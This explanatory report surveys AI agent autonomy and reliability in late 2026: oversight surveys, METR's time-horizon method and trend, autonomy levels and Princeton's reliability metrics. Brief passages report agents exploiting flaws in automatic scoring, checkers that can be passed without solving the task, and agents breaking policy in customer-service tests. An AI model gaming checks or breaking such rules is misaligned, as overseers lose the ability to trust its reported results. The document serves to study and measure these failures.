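# How autonomous and how reliable AI agents are in late 2026, and how experts judge their readiness

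## What an AI agent is and what it means for one to be ready

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through many actions with little or no human help. Today's agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing or code. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after returning an answer, an agent takes an action such as changing a file or opening a web page, reads the result, and acts again until it finishes the work or gives up. Programming is the largest single use so far. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions it sampled from its customers' traffic.

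By late 2026 the best agents finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. But most organisations have people check what agents do. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In that survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved system changes. A survey by Riverbed, which sells IT monitoring software, found that 77% require human approval (The Agile Brand Guide, *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds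 Agentic AI is Reshaping IT*, 2026).

Other surveys make the contrast less clear. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI can act on its own. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either let some changes reach live systems on automatic checks alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. These answers are compatible, because a company may allow a small change to a web page without human review and still require a person to approve a change to its payment system. Allowing an agent to act alone is also poor evidence that it needs no checking. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, published by EconoTimes, reports that of 1,754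 senior leaders surveyed by the accounting firm EY and Oxford Economics, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect faults and recover from them.

### The parts of an agent, and one task from start to finish

Researchers define agents in different ways, but most agree on the parts. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model and a "harness", which many others call a scaffold. The model proposes the next action. The scaffold is the software around the model. It assembles the text the model reads, carries out the proposed actions, enforces permissions and handles errors. Tools are the actions the scaffold makes available, such as searching files or running a program. Memory is whatever the scaffold saves and later gives back to the model, which can read only a limited amount of text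 at once.

Suppose a web shop in Berlin has a daily sales report that lists orders from just after midnight under the previous day. A developer describes the fault in a sentence and asks an agent to fix it. The scaffold combines that sentence with its standing instructions, a list of tools and any notes from earlier sessions (such as the command that runs the project's tests), and sends everything to the model. The model replies with a request to search for the code that produces the report. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

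A few rounds later, the agent finds the cause. The shop stores order times in universal time, which is one hour behind Berlin in winter, and the report sorts orders by the stored date. The model proposes an edit that adds an hour. The scaffold makes the edit and runs the tests at the model's request. The program crashes because the database stores the times as text, and the program cannot add an hour to text. The scaffold includes the error message in the model's next input, and the model proposes converting the text to a time before adding the hour. The tests pass, the model writes a short summary of the repair, and the agent stops.

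The repair is still wrong. Berlin is two hours ahead of universal time in summer, so from the end of March, orders placed between midnight and one o'clock will fall on the wrong day again. The first mistake produced an error message that the model could respond to, but this one produced no signal because all the project's tests use dates in January.

Xu and colleagues treat this checking step as separate from the work itself, and write it as

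S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O)

where T is the task, E₀ the state of the files and applications at the start, τ the record of actions and feedback, E the state now, and O the outcome. V is the check and S its verdict. In the Berlin case V is a set of January tests. A colleague who asks about July applies a different V to the same work and reaches a different verdict.

Better scaffolds help most with errors that leave a trace. According to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a badly formatted action or a failed tool call could derail everything that followed in early agents. Newer systems keep logs and files from which an agent can recover. Catching errors that leave no trace takes a fresh look by a person or another system. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day project in which an agent reproduced a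 published machine-learning result while a separate model session, with no history of the conversation, reviewed plans and evidence. The reviewer found that the project's automatic checker could be satisfied without solving the task, and later caught a stopping rule that would have compared one experiment with a temporary dip in another. Thirty such reviews produced seven critical findings. This is a single case, and the reviewer was itself a language model, so the count doesn't show how many faults both the agent and the reviewer missed.

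A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Runs of the same task can end differently because a model's output varies from one call to the next. A second run on the Berlin fault might use a standard time-zone library and handle summer time correctly. METR therefore launches six runs of every task in its tests.

### Three durations that people confuse

Reports about agents often give a number of hours, which can refer to any of three things. Human time is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. Running time is how long the agent takes. Unsupervised time is how long the agent works without a person looking at its work or answering a question.

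In the Berlin case, a competent contractor who has never seen the code might need two hours. The agent might finish in 20 minutes. If the developer has set it to ask before every command, it may never run for more than 40 seconds without a person. Human time is then 180 times the unsupervised time, and running time is 30 times the unsupervised time. If the developer switches off the approvals and goes to lunch, the unsupervised time rises to 20 minutes or more, though the task is no harder and the agent no more skilled.

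METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. METR (2026) cautions that this is "not the length of time AIs can work independently". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps and look up less. The human times come mostly from contractors new to the material, and an employee who knows the code would often be quicker.

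Figures for the model Claude Opus 4.5 and for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, show how far the durations can diverge. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% chance of success, with a wide margin of error (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes). In Claude Code, the median turn in early 2026 lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic rightly warns against comparing these numbers directly. METR's tests allow no human interaction, while users of Claude Code bring tasks of every size and can watch the screen throughout a turn.

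Long runs have become easier to arrange since then. Xu and colleagues report that programming agents can support work over several days with suitable orchestration. In a project described by Nijkamp and colleagues, the agent kept going for ten days, but a person attended once a day, so it usually worked alone for about a day at a time. Much of the work was training experiments, which take hours whoever starts them. A long run can therefore reflect a hard task, a slow agent or a long wait for a result.

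### Levels of autonomy

Nijkamp and colleagues define autonomy as the share of decisions that an agent makes without a person. That share is hard to count, and several researchers have proposed levels instead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its five levels on what is left for the user to do. It uses the same example at every level, with the same model and tools: a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

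| Level | Role of the user | What the agent does with the request | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports on demand, completes lines of code | The plan and every step |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan, divides the work, can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks which literature to explore further | Gives feedback, pauses the work, requests changes |
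| 4 | Approver | Chooses the data and a report format, and asks only for passwords or a final yes | Approves or rejects, and clears obstacles |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report with analysis and figures | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

The ten-day project sits closest to level 4. The agent woke and acted 211 times and referred 25 matters to the person in charge.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's autonomy is a choice its developer makes, separate from what the agent can do. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, and a weak one can run alone on a narrow, simple job. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work, and level 4 for work with many small decisions where a wrong one does little damage. They also warn that at level 4, a user who only ever clicks "approve" may stop reading what they are approving.

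Their proposed test of autonomy fits this claim less well. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds human help in stages until the agent's success rate reaches a set threshold. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach that threshold. An agent that passes alone gets level 5, even if its developer always releases it with a person in charge. The test therefore measures the highest level at which an agent can do a given set of tasks, which depends on capability as much as on design.

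Graduated scales of this kind go back to work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles, and the car industry has its own for automated driving. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces that history and adopts the five levels to sort company agents by risk. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five levels with an older scale by Morris and colleagues that uses the label "consultant" differently. On the older scale, the consultant is an AI that speaks when a person calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for the human when the agent leads.

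### Capability, reliability and readiness

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and testers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. An average can hide a lot about reliability. METR gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, attempting tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users can learn to avoid the tasks that always fail, but the mixed ones are more troublesome because one success doesn't guarantee another.

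The autonomy people give agents doesn't closely follow either of these. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and they rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that trust and habit matter as well as capability. New users let the agent act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They were still supervising the agent, but had moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

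Readiness, then, is whether an agent is good enough for a particular use, given the task, the checking in place and the cost of an error. A simple calculation shows why all three belong in the definition. If p is the chance that the agent succeeds, d the share of its failures that checking catches, and L the loss from a failure that slips through, then

expected loss per task = (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

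If an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks and checks catch 80% of its failures, two tasks in a hundred fail unnoticed. If a wrong sales report costs the Berlin shop $200, the expected loss is $4 a task, which is probably less than the agent saves. For the same agent editing code that pays suppliers, where a mistake costs $100,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a task. Checks that catch 99% of failures would reduce that to $100, but such checks take time, and using the agent gains nothing if reviewing its work takes as long as doing the task.

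All three quantities depend on more than the agent. The success rate p changes with the task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the same METR update that showed rapid improvement, models were also asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The catch rate d may fall as work gets harder. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and in 67% on complex ones, where step-by-step approval is less practical. L depends partly on whether an action can be undone, and only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. Most mistakes at that time could be undone, but it is hard to judge the worst actions from an average over a million.

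Informed people draw three conclusions from this kind of evidence. Some think autonomy is growing so fast that agents will soon do long, valuable work without supervision. Others think agents are capable but unreliable, because their average success has improved faster than their consistency and their ability to fail safely. A third group thinks agents are ready now for supervised work, in which a person sets the task, checks the result and takes responsibility for it.

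## The view that agents are fast becoming able to work alone

People who expect agents to work alone soon argue mainly from METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI models can finish. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. By this measure, the length of tasks the best models can finish has grown exponentially since 2019, and the growth has not slowed.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, had become hard to interpret. New models were reaching the top scores ever sooner. Test designers also often chose problems because current models failed at them, which skewed any comparison with people. A score of 70% on one benchmark is hard to compare with a score of 40% on another, whereas an hour of skilled work meant much the same in 2019 as it does in 2026.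 In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calls this the most useful framework for making test results intuitive. Cotra, who now works at METR, is among the clearest advocates of the view that agents are advancing very fast.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by choosing tasks, and the 2025 paper used 170 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds. One of these is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands for the operating system) from four file names. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, with only examples to infer the rules from, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30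 times faster.

Each task has an automatic scoring program and must be a single coherent piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

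METR then hires and times skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary mean would. (For attempts of two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary mean is five.) Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the tasks of a minute or more, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking that the task worked.

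To test a new model, METR's staff first try it on a separate set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its skill. They then run it six times on every task in the main set, with limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and the reviewers rescore those runs where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks for each model.

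The last step is to fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

### From success rates to hours

The curve has the form

logit p(t) = a − b·log₂(t)

where t is the human time of a task and p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is likelier and negative when failure is. The number a reflects how capable the agent is, and b is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. Every doubling of t lowers the logit by b.

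At the 50% horizon the logit is zero, so a = b·log₂(t) and the horizon is 2^(a/b). For any other probability p, the horizon is 2^((a − logit p)/b).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope b of 0.6. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6 in the original task suite. With t in hours, a is 0.6 × log₂(10), or about 1.99. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 10 hours halved 2.31 times, or about 2 hours.

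| Human time of the task | Predicted success of this agent |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The fivefold gap in this example matches the finding by Kwa and colleagues that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. Success rates decline gradually as tasks get longer, so the horizon is not a cutoff between success and failure. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours should fail about one in eight tasks that take a person an hour, and should still finish almost a quarter of those that take 40 hours.

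METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. On the curve above, the 99% horizon would be about three minutes.

### How the trend has changed since March 2025

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. That 1,500-fold increase amounts to between ten and eleven doublings in six years, which agrees with the paper's estimate of one doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold each year. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would have risen towards infinity within a finite time.

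The paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with stronger logical reasoning and tool use. This explanation is encouraging for people who expect agents to work alone, because an unsupervised agent has to notice for itself when an approach has failed.

Because test tasks may be tidier than real work, the researchers rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier half. However, even the messy tasks were scored automatically, and the researchers did not rule out slower progress across the full range of a software engineer's work.

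By January 2026 the original suite had too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The extra tasks narrowed the range of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, while the top of its range fell from 21 hours to about 12. The estimates for other models changed more, rising by 55% for GPT-5 and falling by 35% and 57% for two early versions of GPT-4. The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose.

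METR published doubling times for several periods, and the differences matter when comparing them with the latest figure.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days (6.5 months) | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7 times |
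| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Small changes in doubling time make large differences over a year. Shortening it from seven months to 3.6, for example, triples the annual growth. The table shows that progress since 2023 has been faster than the average since 2019. It doesn't show a further acceleration during 2026, since METR's January estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 was already shorter than its November estimate. That difference doesn't prove a slowdown either, because METR changed its tasks between the two estimates.

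The January suite soon became too easy for the models as well. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less. In early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

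Cotra's own predictions show how hard it was to judge progress in that period. In January she had forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so it can't be used to determine which of her views was right. It does suggest caution about any single estimate near the limit of what a test can measure.

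The rate of growth is better established than the individual horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons were much less certain. Statisticians' objections to the measure continue. For example, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

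### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

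The two ends of the series allow a rough check of the doubling time. The best public horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, 20 months later. That is about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months on average. If either figure is wrong by a factor of two, the average could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 5.3 months. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026, so people who said in 2025 that the trend would continue underestimated the growth.

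It is hard to establish how long people need for tasks of this length. Two timed attempts at each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours if everyone succeeded, more than all the human attempts behind the 2025 paper. METR had already relied heavily on estimates for this reason. In January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. An expert's estimate of 30 hours could easily be off by ten, which would make the time horizon less accurate too.

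The November update also compares models directly with people on the same tasks under the same scoring. This avoids part of that problem, because nobody has to guess how long a task should take. Models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks. In an optimisation task, the aim is to improve a measured result, such as a program's speed, as far as possible. This is strong evidence that agents can compete with professionals when the goal is clear and a computer can measure success. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, though models remain weaker where the work depends on judgement.

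Press reports often describe the new horizon as a week of work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. METR's figure is 27 hours, about two-thirds of a 40-hour week. The press description is defensible only if "can finish" means "sometimes finishes", because an agent with a 27-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would complete about 42% of 40-hour tasks.

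Faisal and Newsroom America also state that METR's original chart showed a doubling roughly every four months, but the 2025 paper reported seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models released since 2023, so readers who take the press figure as the starting point will miss most of the acceleration.

### Evidence beyond METR's tasks

In July 2025, METR tested whether the trend depended on its choice of tasks by applying a similar method to nine existing benchmarks that gave some idea of how long the tasks take people. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, but very different time horizons at any given time. METR now expects that horizons across all economically valuable tasks would range over several orders of magnitude, so an agent may complete a programming task that takes a person a day and still fail at other work that takes a person a few minutes.

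Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, without measuring how long tasks take humans. A statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and predicts that the score will rise with α × (C − D) along an S-shaped curve. Fitting the statistical model finds the values that best explain all the known scores together. If an old AI model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new one only on a hard benchmark, a third tested on both can link them, which allows comparisons across years even after the easy benchmark has become saturated. The scale has no natural unit, so a gain of ten points can show that one model is ahead of another but cannot be converted into hours of work. Many of the benchmarks also test answers to questions instead of long sequences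 of actions, so the index is better evidence about general progress than about autonomy.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures but not on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on that setting, and adds that it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so supply the reward, and Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration may not be general. The analysis supports METR's finding of faster growth on checkable tasks but gives little reason to expect the same speed on other tasks.

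### From longer tasks to working alone

A longer horizon doesn't by itself mean that people can leave an agent unsupervised, but there are three good arguments connecting the two.

Exponential growth soon makes up for errors in the level of the horizon. Kwa and colleagues note that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that can independently do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, which delays a milestone by 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and by 12 months if it doubles every 3.6. The argument fails if the error grows with task length. If real month-long projects differ from test tasks more than real one-hour jobs do, each further doubling on the test will bring a smaller gain in practice.

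The same reasoning applies to success rates. If the slope is 0.6, an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% has an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours. Few people would give a day's work to an assistant who fails half the time, but the 80% horizon is only 2.3 doublings behind, so at the current pace it would reach 27 hours in a little over eight months. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher success rates. On this account, unreliability delays autonomy but doesn't prevent it. However, the delay grows quickly as the required success rate rises. On the same curve, a 99% horizon is 7.7 doublings behind, or about 28 months at the current pace, and no one has measured whether the curve holds that far out.

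The remaining argument is that agents now help to build their successors. In early November 2026, METR published a redacted report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires overall capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The company said in its stock market filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has already met it. She did not work on the investigation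 and presents this as her own opinion.

If the effect compounds, extrapolating from past doubling times would underestimate future progress. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published a scenario of very rapid progress called *AI 2027*, also changed their forecasts after reading METR's estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of that scenario, and they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching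 that point before 2029.

METR's estimate is important evidence of how useful agents have become, but weaker evidence that they can work alone. It covers one company, and its lower end of 1.3 times would be a modest gain. A research team can also double its pace while supervising every agent closely, if each researcher assigns several tasks at once and checks the results. The acceleration would then depend partly on the researchers, and would slow once they had more to review than they could manage.

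Even without compounding, the trend leads to early dates. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that models would reach a one-month horizon, which they took as 167 hours of work, between late 2028 and early 2031. The best public models were at 27 hours in November 2026, so they need 2.6 more doublings to get there. That would take until mid-2028 at the original pace of seven months per doubling, or until around September 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling.

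## The view that agents are capable but not dependable

METR calculates its time horizons from average success rates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that these averages have risen quickly, but they argue that an average leaves out most of what a person needs to know before letting an agent work unsupervised. An average doesn't show whether the agent will succeed again on a task it solved yesterday, whether its stated confidence predicts whether it is right, or how much damage its failures do.

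In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models and found that two years of rapid gains in capability had produced only small gains in reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain the difference in *New Paper*, their summary for general readers: accuracy is about how often an agent fails, and reliability is about how it fails.

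### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose an airline tests two agents on the same 100 refund requests, running each request many times, and both agents succeed on 80% of runs. The steady agent handles the same 80 requests correctly every time and always fails on the other 20. The erratic agent handles each request correctly on 80% of runs.

The airline can use the steady agent by sending the 20 troublesome requests (perhaps those involving two currencies) to its staff. It can't divide the work this way with the erratic agent, which may fail on any request.

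Testers separate such agents with two measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If p_t is the agent's chance of success on task t, T is the number of tasks and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = (1/T) Σ [1 − (1 − p_t)^k]

pass^k = (1/T) Σ (p_t)^k

Rabanser and colleagues add a score called outcome consistency. It starts from p̂_t, the share of runs of task t that actually succeeded. Results that are either pass or fail vary most when half the runs succeed, and their variance, p̂_t(1 − p̂_t), is then 0.25. Dividing the observed variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p̂_t − 1)², so the average over all tasks is

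C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂_t − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic agent succeeds 80% of the time, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all runs | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| pass^10 | 80% | 11% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

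The erratic agent is the better choice when failures matter little and successes can be recognised, as when a program checks five attempted proofs and keeps the one that works. It is a much worse choice for paying refunds, where every run has to be correct.

Outcome consistency has to be read alongside the success rate, because an agent that fails at everything scores a perfect 1. A very high success rate also guarantees a high consistency score. An agent that succeeds on 99% of runs can't score below 0.96, however its failures are spread across tasks. Using only a few runs per task makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would by luck succeed every time on about a third of the tasks, and its average score would be about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

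### How the Princeton framework measures reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) from industries where failures can kill, such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Engineers in these fields define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The researchers don't think anyone can yet calculate this probability for agents, because nobody can list the situations an agent will meet and people disagree about what counts as a failure. Their scores run from 0 to 1 and allow comparisons between agents, but they aren't probabilities.

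**Consistency** combines outcome consistency with two other scores of equal weight. One compares the mix and order of actions an agent takes in different runs of a task. The other measures how much cost and running time vary between runs. An agent that uses 1,000 units of text on a request one day and 50,000 the next is hard to budget for, even if it succeeds both times. The researchers acknowledge that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use, so they suggest that users drop or reweight any scores that don't suit their purpose.

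**Robustness** is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. To alter the conditions, the researchers have a language model reword each request five times to mimic how people type, with abbreviations, missing words and typos. They also change the format of the data, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM or a field has a new name, and they inject faults such as timeouts and server errors into the agent's tool calls.

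**Predictability** depends on what the agent reports about its own work. After each task, the researchers ask it for a number from 0 to 100 expressing its confidence that it succeeded. To measure calibration, they sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its actual success rate:

P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, ȳ_b is the group's success rate and c̄_b is its average confidence. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and gets 45 right, which is 75%. On another 40 tasks it reports 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The error is 0.15 in the larger group and zero in the smaller one, so calibration is 1 − 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.91.

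To decide which results to check, a company needs more than good calibration. If the erratic agent answered "80%" after every refund, its calibration would be perfect, but its answers wouldn't help anyone find the mistakes. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing gives 0.5. If an agent has good discrimination, a company can accept the most confident half of its results and send the rest to staff, even if the percentages themselves are too high.

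The overall predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so it rewards both calibration and discrimination. The researchers use agents' own reports of their confidence because ordinary customers can't see a commercial model's internal probabilities. Having a separate model review the work might give better warnings, but it would cost more.

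**Safety** has a narrow meaning here, limited to the harm an agent does while carrying out a legitimate task. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules. In the airline tests, an agent must not change a booking without the customer's agreement, charge or refund the wrong amount, skip identity checks or bend policy for a customer who pleads or threatens. Each run with a violation receives a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to the worst thing the agent did. If S_comp is the share of runs without a violation, and S_harm is 1 minus the average weight of the runs with one, then

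safety = 1 − (1 − S_comp) × (1 − S_harm)

The first bracket is how often violations happen and the second is how bad they are on average.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst harm comes from rare events, which an average hides. An agent that does something catastrophic in one run out of a hundred has a safety score of 0.99, which would raise its overall score if it were included. They therefore treat safety as a separate constraint, so good results elsewhere can't offset a decline in it.

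The safety score has some of the same weakness even on its own. An agent that commits a trivial violation in four of a hundred runs also scores 0.99, since 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. A company choosing between the two agents would have to look at the violations themselves.

### What the researchers tested

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench, a simulated customer asks an airline's agent to book, change or cancel a flight, and the agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

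They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench gives examples, including answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy said it couldn't cancel. Such errors distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy. If an agent solves a task and reports high confidence, but a faulty key marks it wrong, the agent looks overconfident. Calibration improved noticeably after they removed the bad tasks.

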